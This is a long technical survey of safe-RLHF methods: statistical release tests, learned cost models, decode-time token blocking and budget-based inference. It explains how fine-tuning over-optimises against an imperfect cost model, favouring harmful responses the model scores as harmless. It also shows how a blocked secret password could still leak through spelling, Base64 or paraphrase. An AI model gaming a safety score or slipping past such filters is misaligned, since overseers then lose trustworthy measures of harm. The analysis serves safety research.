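The theorem counts "No Solution Found" as safe, so a program that never released anything would satisfy it. After that result, the developer could go back to the base model, as Chittepu and colleagues mention, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the base model is safe. If the developer instead trains another model and tests it on the same held-out prompts, the problem of repeated testing returns.

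The assumption that the average test cost is approximately normally distributed can fail badly when disasters are rare. Suppose one response in 100,000 has a cost of a million and all the others have a cost of 0. The true average is 10. A test of 4,000 responses has a 96% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the measured average, the standard deviation and the bound are all 0. With a limit of 1, the model would pass 96% of the time, even though the test is meant to pass a model that exceeds the limit at most 10% of the time.

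Chittepu and colleagues give a version using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any costs within a known range. In this example, it would give a bound of about 17,000 even after a clean test, so the program would correctly block the model's release. It would also block a perfectly safe model with the same range of possible costs, because 4,000 samples are too few to distinguish the two.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem but are not a demanding test of it. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 10%, which matches the theorem's bound for δ = 0.1. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every model also passed the final test, so the trials provide no example of the test rejecting a bad model.

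In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met only the first three limits, while their method met all five. They ran each setting only once.

The stricter constraint didn't seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the model's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a difference that is only borderline statistically significant.

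The test certifies the average score from a particular cost model. That model is trained only on comparisons between responses, so its zero point is arbitrary, as it is for rewards. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm unless someone has checked which responses score above it.

The cost model itself still classified about 1% to 3% of the responses from models trained with this method as harmful. A developer could apply the same final test to the share of harmful responses by giving them a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0. If none of 4,000 test responses were classified as harmful, the exact version of the 3/*n* rule would certify a rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence, but only for harm that the cost model recognises.

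## Learned cost models: limiting an estimate of harm

The release test and most of the training methods described so far limit the average score from a cost model. The second premise in the argument for safe conversations is that this score measures true harm. A cost model can be fairly accurate on its own training data but much less accurate on text from a newly trained language model, partly because fine-tuning favours harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless.

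### Comparisons and labels

Dai and colleagues collected two kinds of judgement about harm. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt by how harmful they were. For a pair in which *y*₊ is the more harmful response and *y*₋ the less harmful one, the cost model *ĉ* has the loss

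$$-\ln\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y_+)-\hat c(x,y_-)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_+\,\hat c(x,y_+)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_-\,\hat c(x,y_-)\big),$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and each *s* is +1 if the label is "unsafe" and −1 if it is "safe". Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss that developers also use for reward models. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

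Dai and colleagues also interpret the labels as comparisons, between *y* and a hypothetical response on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. The chance that an annotator would find *y* more harmful than this borderline response is then σ(*ĉ*).

Suppose an unsafe response scores 2 and a safe one scores −1. The comparison contributes 0.05 to the loss and the two labels contribute 0.44. If both scores rise by 5, the difference is still 3, so the comparison still contributes 0.05. The labels now contribute 4.02, nearly all of it from the safe response, which now scores 4.

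Without the labels, training couldn't distinguish these two sets of scores. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so the shift could differ for every prompt. A cost model trained only on comparisons could score a polite refusal to one prompt at 3 and burglary instructions for another at −3, while ranking the responses to each prompt perfectly. The loss doesn't prevent such shifts, though the network's shared weights probably prevent the most extreme ones.

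At a fixed multiplier λ, such a shift does not change the best policy. It multiplies the weights of all responses to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But it changes the average cost, and therefore the λ needed to meet the limit. In the four-response example, subtracting 1 from every cost gives *bb* a cost of 0 and the other responses −1. The average cost without a penalty is then −0.36, below the limit of 0.05. Training would therefore leave λ at zero, and the policy would write *bb* 64% of the time.

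Chittepu and colleagues leave out the label terms, so the zero point of their cost model is arbitrary. There are other ways to set a zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject all the responses to a prompt and gives this option a reward of 0, so a positive score means that a response is better than rejecting everything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that applications such as safety checks may need an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities. Calibration also needs data beyond comparisons between responses.

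Labels are also noisy. Dai and colleagues report only 66.5% agreement between annotators on safety. Their first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.5% and 85.9% for the models from the next two rounds. The provocative prompts added from the second round on probably made the task harder.

### Can comparisons outweigh the labels?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that comparisons can push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range, because comparisons outnumber labels once a prompt has more than a few responses. Five responses to one prompt have five labels but ten comparisons. Suppose all five are safe and all scores start at zero. Each of the most harmful response's four comparisons pushes its score up by 0.5, while its label pushes the score down by only 0.5, so the score rises above zero.

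This calculation counts each label once, but Dai and colleagues' loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so each of the five labels counts four times. The comparisons and labels then push the most harmful response's score equally hard in opposite directions at first, and that score starts to fall as soon as the others have fallen. The comparisons and labels needn't conflict in the long run either, since scores of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 satisfy them all. They can still conflict if annotators contradict one another or if the network can't represent suitable scores.

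The paper instead drops comparisons. Its cost model is Llama-2-7B with a classifier on top, trained on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people labelled safe or unsafe. The pairs include harmless responses with alarming words in them, such as educational text about ethical hacking. Annotators ignored the user's intent and labelled anything with a possible malicious use unsafe. They therefore didn't have to distinguish the pharmacist from the poisoner, but an answer that is useful to a pharmacist is treated as harmful if a poisoner could misuse it.

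The paper reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. For example, it rated as unsafe a response that advised a novelist to call a locksmith, since a lock can't realistically be picked without tools. Both cost models then scored 1,000 responses written by the Safe RLHF language model. The new cost model rated 786 safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 safe, and the experts confirmed 86, so it recognised at most 12% of the safe responses.

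On the 450 prompts of XSTest, human reviewers judged 400 of the Safe RLHF model's responses correct. The count was 412 using the new cost model's scores, but only 32 using those of Safe RLHF's cost model. Keywords may explain part of that low count, but a misplaced zero point would produce a similar result, because a model that scores nearly everything above zero fails even on plain refusals. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

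It also isn't settled whether classifiers make better cost models. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined model. The two groups used different data, which may matter more than the loss.

### How error in the score becomes harm

Let *c* be the true cost of a response and *ĉ* the estimate. For any single response, *c* is at most *ĉ* plus the amount by which *ĉ* is too low. Averaging over the prompts and the responses of the policy π gives

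$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(c-\hat c,\,0)\big].$$

Training limits the first term on the right. If costs are only ever 0 or 1, the second term is the share of responses that are harmful but scored as harmless. This share is for text that the new policy writes. Developers usually measure a cost model's accuracy on text from an earlier model, such as the reference model. To convert an average over one model's text into an average over the other's, each response has to be reweighted:

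$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(c-\hat c,0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\max(c-\hat c,0)\right].$$

The best policy with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a weight proportional to e^((*r* − λ*ĉ*)/β), which is largest when the reward is high and the estimated cost is low. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same exponential reweighting for reward models. If the cost model assigns no cost to a harmful response, that response's weight depends only on its reward.

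A small average error on reference text therefore does not by itself ensure that the cost estimate is accurate after fine-tuning. All of that error can come from one rare harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless. A policy that always writes this response has an estimated cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. The estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only if the average error stays small when multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase any response's probability.

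### A 2% miss rate before and after training

Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and the cost model misses 2% of those. It never scores a harmless response as harmful. Missed harmful responses then make up 1% of the reference model's text. Harmful responses have a reward of 3, harmless ones have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The closed-form solution gives these shares:

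| Kind of response | Estimated cost | Reference model | Limit of 5% | Limit of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 50% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| Harmful and recognised | 1 | 49% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Harmful but missed | 0 | 1% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| All harmful responses | | 50% | 32.2% | 28.7% |

The policy with a 5% limit meets that limit exactly according to the cost model, but 32.2% of its responses are harmful. The cost model hasn't changed, but it now misses 84% of the harmful responses. Tightening the limit to zero removes the remaining harmful responses that the cost model recognises and makes those it misses slightly more common.

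The result depends on how much reward the harmful responses bring. Under a limit of zero, 89% of responses would be harmful with a reward of 6, compared with 2% with no reward advantage. A miss rate of 2% is also optimistic, since Dai and colleagues' later models misclassified about 15% of test responses, counting errors in both directions.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers call this problem over-optimisation, and they have mostly studied it with reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced a way to measure it. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and labels the data for smaller reward models. Researchers then optimise against a small model and check the results with the gold one. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the small model's score almost always keeps rising, while true quality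 rises for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the learned reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Responses became 87 words longer on average, and many reached the maximum length.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more data from the old policy may not help. If a network can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit to the old policy's responses is generally not its best fit to the new policy's, even with unlimited data.

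There is less direct evidence about cost models, and some of it is encouraging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trained a language model against its new cost model, which then passed 898 of 1,000 responses. Human experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. The same cost model wrongly passed 72 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, which had been trained against a different cost model. So training against the new cost model didn't visibly increase its misses, unlike in the worked example. Still, the 56 misses alone mean that at least 5.6% of the responses were harmful.

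The choice of judge also affects how large the improvement looks. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the paper's own cost model rated 106 of the new model's responses safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's. People who compared the two models on 1,172 prompts found the new model more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455.

### What "certifiable" covers

The guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* comes from its fixed penalty, which is λ times the amount by which the average estimated cost exceeds the limit. A policy within the limit pays nothing. If the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit, its extra reward must therefore be worth at least the penalty. That extra reward can't be larger than the range *R* of possible rewards, so

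$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat c]\;\le\; d+\frac{R}{\lambda}.$$

If rewards span 10 points, λ = 1,000 keeps the excess below 0.01. The experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial and error rather than calculated from the theorem's requirement. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

More importantly, the bound applies to *ĉ*. In the worked example, even an infinitely large λ would leave 28.7% of responses harmful.

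### What a KL penalty can and can't do

A KL penalty limits how common the missed responses can become. Let *q* be their share of the reference model's text and *p* their share of the new policy's. If the average KL divergence between the two models is at most *D*, then

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\; D,$$

because sorting responses into two groups, missed and other, can't increase the divergence. With *q* = 1% and *D* = 0.1, *p* is at most about 8%. The policy with the 5% limit in the worked example has a divergence of 0.99, for which the bound is about 35%, compared with an actual share of 27%. Once *D* reaches ln 100, or 4.6, the bound no longer rules anything out.

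This is a guarantee if people have measured *q* by labelling a sample of the reference model's responses. It weakens as training moves the model further from the reference, and keeping the model close makes it less helpful. In the example, doubling β to 2 would reduce the missed responses from 28.7% to 8.2% under a limit of zero, but it would also weaken the pull towards any good response with a high reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that KL control limits the damage from an imperfect score but "does not repair the proxy itself".

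The bound above also relies on costs between 0 and 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the token-level process to study what happens when errors in a reward have no such limit. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero. They do this by very occasionally writing responses with huge scores. A worthless response that scores 1,000 still adds 10 to the average if it appears 1% of the time.

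Kwa and colleagues also prove that reducing the penalty can raise true quality to any level if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. The scores of the two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but they expect independence to fail in practice. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed problem for costs by using a cost model whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

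### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar text

Cost models are a kind of safety classifier, and recent tests show that such classifiers can be much less accurate on new text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in which a classifier's F1 score fell from 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data to 0.448 on test data that didn't. F1 combines the share of unsafe examples that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of the best of ten classifiers fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones, which may also have been harder.

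*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four language models under several kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. Another judge had already flagged every response as harmful, so the cases were harder to classify than ordinary text. The paper also found that many attacks appear more successful than they are because they find harmless text that a judge mistakes for harmful. Some generate thousands of responses and keep one that the judge flags. Fine-tuning over-optimises in the opposite direction, by favouring harmful text that a cost model mistakes for harmless.

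Training on more varied data seems to help. *UniGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on agent records and safety policies in formats that its own model hadn't been trained on. A classifier specialised in agent records did best on agent records but worse on the policies, and one specialised in policies failed on agent records. The small UniGuard model was fairly accurate on both, with an average F1 score 45 points above that of a general classifier of the same size. These results cover only three test sets, though, and a newly fine-tuned language model may write text unlike any of them.

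### Constraints in a model's internal representations

Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn limits on harm from the language model's own internal numbers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, before it computes the next token's probabilities. A small extra network converts the representation at the end of a text into a list of features *f*. The text counts as safe if

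$$\phi_k\cdot f\le \xi_k\quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,K.$$

Each inequality allows the features on one side of a flat boundary. Together the boundaries enclose a region called a polytope, and different boundaries tend to respond to different kinds of harm. Training learns the boundaries φₖ and the thresholds ξₖ from safe and unsafe labels, so labels set the zero point here too.

The idea comes from a theorem about CMDPs. If costs are weighted sums of features, and several policies are known to meet every cost limit, then any policy whose expected features are a mixture of theirs meets the limits too. These mixtures form a safe region, but computing it exactly would take far too long with so many features, so Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead. The theorem doesn't apply to the classifier, because the classifier classifies single texts, not the average features of whole policies.

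The polytope classified 91.2% of test examples correctly for Llama2-7B and 84.0% for Qwen2-1.5B. An ordinary network of similar size reached 97.3% and 87.6%, so the polytope was less accurate, though its boundaries are easier to interpret. Training used examples from the three most effective attacks on each model. When Chen and colleagues used the boundaries to steer the model's responses, the average success rate of nine attacks fell, which suggests that the boundaries generalise somewhat to unfamiliar attacks.

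### Scoring unfinished text

Chen and colleagues learn their boundaries from finished texts but apply them at every token. That raises a difficulty for any method that intervenes before a response is complete. Most cost models score whole responses, and the cost of a prefix depends on how the text continues. It is the prediction

$$V_c^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[c(x,y)\big],$$

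where *y* is a complete response that starts with the prefix *s* and that the policy π finishes.

In the four-response example, the prefix *b* leads to the harmful response *bb* half the time under the reference model, 73% of the time under the best policy without a limit, and 7.3% of the time under the best policy with a 5% limit. All three are correct expected costs of *b*, whereas the finished response *bb* has a cost of 1 whichever model wrote it.

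A developer can train a predictor by giving every prefix the label of the response it came from. With enough data and a flexible network, the predictor learns how often responses with that prefix turn out to be unsafe. But this frequency is for the model that wrote the training data, so the predictions are out of date once fine-tuning changes the language model, even if every label is correct. A cost model for finished responses doesn't have this particular problem.

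If a response has already revealed someone's home address, nothing that follows can undo it, so the harm is known without prediction. But the prefix "To get past the alarm, a burglar would" might continue with instructions or with advice on buying a better alarm. A detector trained on finished text might miss the danger in such a prefix or flag it wrongly, depending on which finished texts the prefix resembles.

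Finding where a text becomes unsafe is hard even after the text is finished. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* describes a system that came third in the competition's safety task. It reports that the system's score for locating unsafe steps reflected the distribution of the labels rather than an ability to find those steps.

### Ways to reduce the error

One remedy is an ensemble, which scores each response with several cost models and uses the highest score as the cost. In the worked example, suppose two cost models each miss 2% of harmful responses, independently. Only 0.04% of harmful responses are then missed by both, and under a limit of zero, adding the second model reduces the share of harmful responses from 28.7% to 0.8%. If the two models miss the same responses, the second makes no difference. Models trained on the same labels probably share many of their errors, so an ensemble guarantees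 little unless someone has measured how often all its models miss the same response.

Another method is to make the score deliberately pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. A language model trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but one trained against the pessimistic model did better without it. A pessimistic cost model would score unfamiliar responses as more harmful. This works if the added cost is at least as large as the cost model's error on the text the policy later writes, which is hard to check in advance.

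The safety margin of Chittepu and colleagues accounts only for chance variation in the average score. In the worked example with a limit of zero, every response has an estimated cost of 0, so the scores don't vary and the margin is zero. The policy would meet the limit exactly and pass the final test, even though 28.7% of its responses are harmful.

People can find the harmful responses that the cost model misses by labelling new responses from the trained policy. In the example, these missed responses make up 1% of the reference model's text but more than a quarter of the trained policy's, so people who label 1,000 of the policy's responses would find well over 200 of them. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each of their three rounds. Retraining the cost model can correct the errors that people find, but the next round of fine-tuning may make other errors more common.

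Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels. They retrain the reward model with more weight on responses that have become more common, which requires no new text or human judgements. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this produced better language models than standard RLHF. In the worked example, each missed response would count about 27 times as much as before. The method works only if the old sample contains some of these responses. If it contains only a few, the retrained model depends heavily on them, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows with the largest weight.

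People can also label a final sample of responses from the finished model. The 3/*n* rule still applies, but the bound no longer depends on the cost model, so it also covers harm that the cost model misses, to the extent that the labels are correct. Labelling thousands of responses takes a lot of work, and the developer has to repeat it after every change to the model.

When a program can define the harm exactly, a rule-based check can replace a learned score. For example, it can detect a banned word or a customer's account number without estimation error. Rules for broader kinds of harm are approximate, as learned scores are. The *Writerslogic* system used a language model to judge whether a question was harmful and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages to detect refusals. Combining these with other classifiers raised its F1 score to 0.66, but it still rated some harmless questions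 unsafe because they were phrased like attacks.

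## Enforcing limits while the text is being generated

Fine-tuning can make harmful text rare, but an ordinary network still gives every token some probability. The sampling program can check the prefix each token would produce before adding it, and block the token if that prefix is not allowed. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that such blocking removes continuations altogether instead of only making them less likely. This gives a hard guarantee whenever the program can work out which tokens to block, which is easy for a secret password but very hard for dangerous advice.

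### Blocking a secret string

Suppose a chatbot's instructions contain the password "bluebird", which the chatbot must never print. A program can enforce this with a finite automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Here the state is the length of the longest beginning of the password that the text currently ends with, so there are nine states, from 0 (no match) to 8 (the whole password).

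After "the blue", the automaton is in state 4, and a "b" moves it to state 5. From state 5, an "i" leads to state 6, but an "l" leads to state 2, because "bluebl" ends in "bl". Most other characters lead back to state 0. The automaton never leaves state 8, because the password has already been printed by then and can't be removed.

Tokens complicate this because one token often covers several characters. Before each step, the program runs the automaton through all the characters of every candidate token and blocks the token if the automaton reaches state 8 anywhere along the way:

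| Candidate token | After "the th" (state 0) | After "the blueb" (state 5) |
|---|---|---|
| "ird" | Allowed, leads to state 0 | Blocked |
| "irds" | Allowed, leads to state 0 | Blocked |
| "irth" | Allowed, leads to state 0 | Allowed, leads to state 0 |
| "lue" | Allowed, leads to state 0 | Allowed, leads to state 4 |
| "bluebirds" | Blocked | Blocked |

A program that checked only the last few characters after each token could miss the password if the token "irds" completed it and added another letter. Banning "ird" everywhere would prevent the chatbot from writing "third".

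Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) ran into this second problem in *Don't Say It!*, where they had language models play Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. One of their methods banned tokens for the whole response, whatever the context. On one Italian card, the forbidden phrase contained the short words "per" and "la", and the method banned 2,171 tokens, including "permitting".

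The password rule needs a table of 1.28 million entries, one for each combination of the 160,000 tokens in the vocabulary and the eight states other than the forbidden one. The program can compute this table once, beforehand. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives a general construction that turns any automaton over characters into one over tokens. The construction covers every way of splitting the text into tokens, so it also handles a password that the model spells out in unusual pieces.

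### The general rule and its proof

For any rule that an automaton can check, let *q* be the current state and *A*(*q*) the set of tokens from which at least one permitted ending can still be reached. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde\pi(v\mid s)=\frac{\pi(v\mid s)\,\mathbf 1\{v\in A(q)\}}{\sum_{w\in A(q)}\pi(w\mid s)}.$$

The end token is in *A*(*q*) only if the text so far is permitted. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every finished response then obeys the rule, because each step leaves a prefix that can be completed into a permitted text, and the response can end only when its text is permitted.

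The proof makes no assumption about the prompt, the model's weights or the probability of the prefix, so it covers untested prompts, which sampling can't do. It also holds despite the huge number of possible prefixes, because the program's table only has to be correct for each state.

*Attention Meets Reachability* also covers grammars, which can describe nested structures such as nested brackets. Checking text against a grammar can require unlimited memory, so it may take much longer. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars that permit the same texts also block the same tokens, but the computation per token can stay constant for one and grow with the square of the text's length for the other.

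The rule also has to stay the same throughout the response. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies systems in which new rules arrive after the model has written part of the text. If the company changed its password partway through a response, the text already written might contain the new password.

### When the permitted endings run out

The password rule never leaves the program stuck, because the program can always end the response, but other rules can. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) add an automaton's state to the state of a decision process and block any action that would immediately break the rule. They note that this guarantees safety only if a safe action always exists. Otherwise, the program has to identify actions that would later leave it without a safe one, which requires the transitions. These are known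 for text, though a robot may have to learn them.

Length limits create a common dead end. A response in JSON, a standard data format, must close every bracket it opens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the maximum length. Each step is allowed because the brackets could still be closed later, but the program cuts the text off first. As far as Dang, Song and colleagues know, widely used tools such as Outlines and XGrammar don't prevent this.

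Their own method works backwards from the permitted endings. For each number of remaining tokens, it finds the states that can reach a permitted ending in exactly that many steps. If two brackets are open and there is room for only two more tokens, it blocks everything except closing brackets. The output then obeys the rule within the length limit, if a permitted output of that length exists.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) gets a similar guarantee by always keeping one complete, checked ending in reserve. The program departs from this ending only to choose a token that has its own checked ending. If it finds nothing better, it outputs the ending it has in reserve.

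### What blocking does to the permitted text

Blocking one token at a time can distort the choice among permitted responses. In the four-response example, the best policy without a limit starts with *b* 88% of the time, and most of those responses are the harmful *bb*. If a program blocks the second *b*, they all become *ba*, so *ba* appears 88% of the time. The best policy under a complete ban writes *ba* only 66.5% of the time, because it starts with *b* less often. Both policies are safe, but after the KL penalty the one with blocking scores 1.90, compared with 2.02 for the best one.

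Alpay and Senturk give a more extreme case. A rule permits only the outputs "a" and "ba", and the model starts with "b" 40% of the time but rarely follows it with "a". Blocking forces the model to add the "a", so "ba" makes up 40% of the outputs. If the program instead discarded every forbidden output and tried again, "ba" would make up 6.25%.

Regenerating the text until it is permitted gives the right proportions but is too slow to be practical when permitted outputs are rare. Dang and colleagues use a compromise called sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial texts at once and regularly replaces the less promising ones with copies of better ones. The results approach the right proportions as the number of partial texts grows.

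Fine-tuning can also help. *GrammarRL* (2026) applies the blocking while the model writes its training responses, so reinforcement learning improves the model and the blocking as a combined system, which is how they will later run. Training improves the permitted text, while the blocking still guarantees that the limits are met.

### How the meaning escapes

The automaton guarantees that the eight characters never appear in a row, but the company presumably wants to stop anyone from learning the password at all. The chatbot can still write "b-l-u-e-b-i-r-d", spell the word backwards, or describe a small North American songbird named for its colour. It can also print "Ymx1ZWJpcmQ=", which is the same word in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. A developer can add an automaton for each of these, but a user can always suggest another code.

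Blocking can reveal the password. Someone who asks the chatbot to repeat a list of common passwords may notice that it can't repeat one of them. Keeping the password out of the prompt would protect it better.

String rules can also fail when no user is trying to evade them. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, blocked every token that would have completed a word sequence copied from the training data. The models often produced near copies instead, with changed punctuation, spelling mistakes or synonyms.

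The Taboo study measured how much meaning still gets through when words are blocked. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, followed the game's rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 91.2% when the prompt listed them and 98.5% when the program banned their tokens. Nearly all the remaining failures under blocking gave away the answer itself, which wasn't on the list of forbidden words. Across the models in the study, people guessed the right word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking and 23% of those written with prompting alone. With eight guessers and 80 cards, chance may explain part of this difference. A correct guess is a success in Taboo, but if the answer were a password, it would be a leak that the automaton wouldn't detect.

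### Turning a limit into a remaining budget

Harm from a chatbot is usually measured by a score rather than by forbidden strings, and a limit may apply to the total score of a response. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to handle such limits for robots and other physical systems by treating the limit as a budget and adding the amount left to the state. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models as InferenceGuard. InferenceGuard changes only how the program picks the text, not the model's weights.

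The remaining budget *z* starts at the limit *d*. After each token, the program subtracts that token's cost:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

With a discount factor γ of 1, costs of 3, 4 and 2 reduce a budget of 10 to 1, and another cost of 2 exceeds what is left. When γ is below 1, dividing by γ keeps the remaining budget on the same scale as the next cost. Ji and colleagues used γ = 0.999 and at most 128 tokens, so even the last token's cost counts for about 88% of its full value.

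A response gets its ordinary helpfulness score while the remaining budget *z* is positive. If *z* falls to zero or below, the score becomes minus infinity. The limit is now part of the objective, so the problem no longer has a separate constraint or multiplier.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for this new problem has a finite expected score, it keeps every response within the budget, apart from events of probability zero. The proof is short. If overspending had any positive probability, however small, the expected score would be minus infinity. The theorem has three important conditions:

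- Costs are never negative. Otherwise, harmless text could refill the budget.
- Some policy has a finite score. For every prompt, there has to be a response that stays within the budget. A refusal with a cost of zero is enough.
- The cost function is given. The theorem limits whatever that function measures, including the errors of a learned cost model.

InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty because a program can't calculate with an infinite one. For an ideal policy, this matters less than it did for RePO, whose ban required an unlimited penalty. InferenceGuard's objective has no KL penalty and text has deterministic transitions, so the ideal policy can pick the best response for each prompt. A finite penalty is therefore enough if it makes every over-budget response score worse than some safe one.

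### What the budget adds to the prefix

For a robot, the remaining budget adds information to the state, because a pendulum's current angle and speed, for example, don't show how much of the budget its earlier movements used. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state in a double-pendulum task, the learned policy became too cautious, used less of its budget and did the task worse.

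Anyone who knows the limit and the cost function can compute the budget from the text prefix, so adding it to the state adds no information. It can still make learning easier, because the network doesn't have to work out the budget from the text. The closest evidence comes from Quint and colleagues, who gave simulated robots a rounded measure of their distance to the nearest hazard, which the robots could already have derived from their sensor readings. Violations at the end of training were lower in nine of twelve tasks, though the robots sometimes did worse at the task itself.

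Adding the budget to a generation method doesn't help much unless the method looks ahead. Ji and colleagues also added it to two methods that choose one token at a time and found it ineffective. The budget has no influence on those methods until it runs out, and by then they can't change the tokens already chosen.

### Why "almost surely" came out at 91%

InferenceGuard looks ahead by sampling. In the main experiments, it generated up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32, sampling 128 candidates for each block and keeping the best quarter. A small extra network, called a critic, used the language model's internal representations and the remaining budget to predict whether each unfinished response would stay within the budget and how helpful it would be.

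Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with a budget of 10. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 had already been fine-tuned for safety. "Best of 500" means that the program wrote 500 complete responses and returned the one with the best score:

| Model and method | Within budget | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per response |
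|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500, fixed multiplier of 10 | 54.01% | 5.51 | −1.44 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500, budget | 65.74% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 91.04% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 75.89% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

The fixed multiplier gave Alpaca-7B the lowest average cost but left nearly half of its responses over the budget. InferenceGuard had a slightly higher average cost and far fewer responses over the budget.

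Almost 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses still exceeded a limit that, according to the theorem, the best policy never exceeds. This can happen because InferenceGuard is a search that may not find the best policy. If none of the candidates for a block looks safe, the program tries once more, avoiding tokens that have just failed. If the second attempt fails too, it continues with the candidates it has.

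Suppose only one in 1,000 continuations of some prompt is safe. The best policy would pick a safe one every time, but two rounds of 128 independent samples would have only about a 23% chance of containing one. Largely because of fine-tuning, Beaver-7B-v3 already wrote safe responses much more often than the other model, which probably explains most of the difference between the two.

A program could refuse whenever its search failed. If the refusal itself fit within the budget, every response would then satisfy the limit as measured by the cost function in use, but the program would refuse more often.

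The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. The average costs in the table are often negative, so the cost model must have given some text negative scores. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so even 100% means only that it scored no response over the budget. If that run covered all 3,400 test prompts, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate on similar prompts below about 0.09%, as measured by this cost model.

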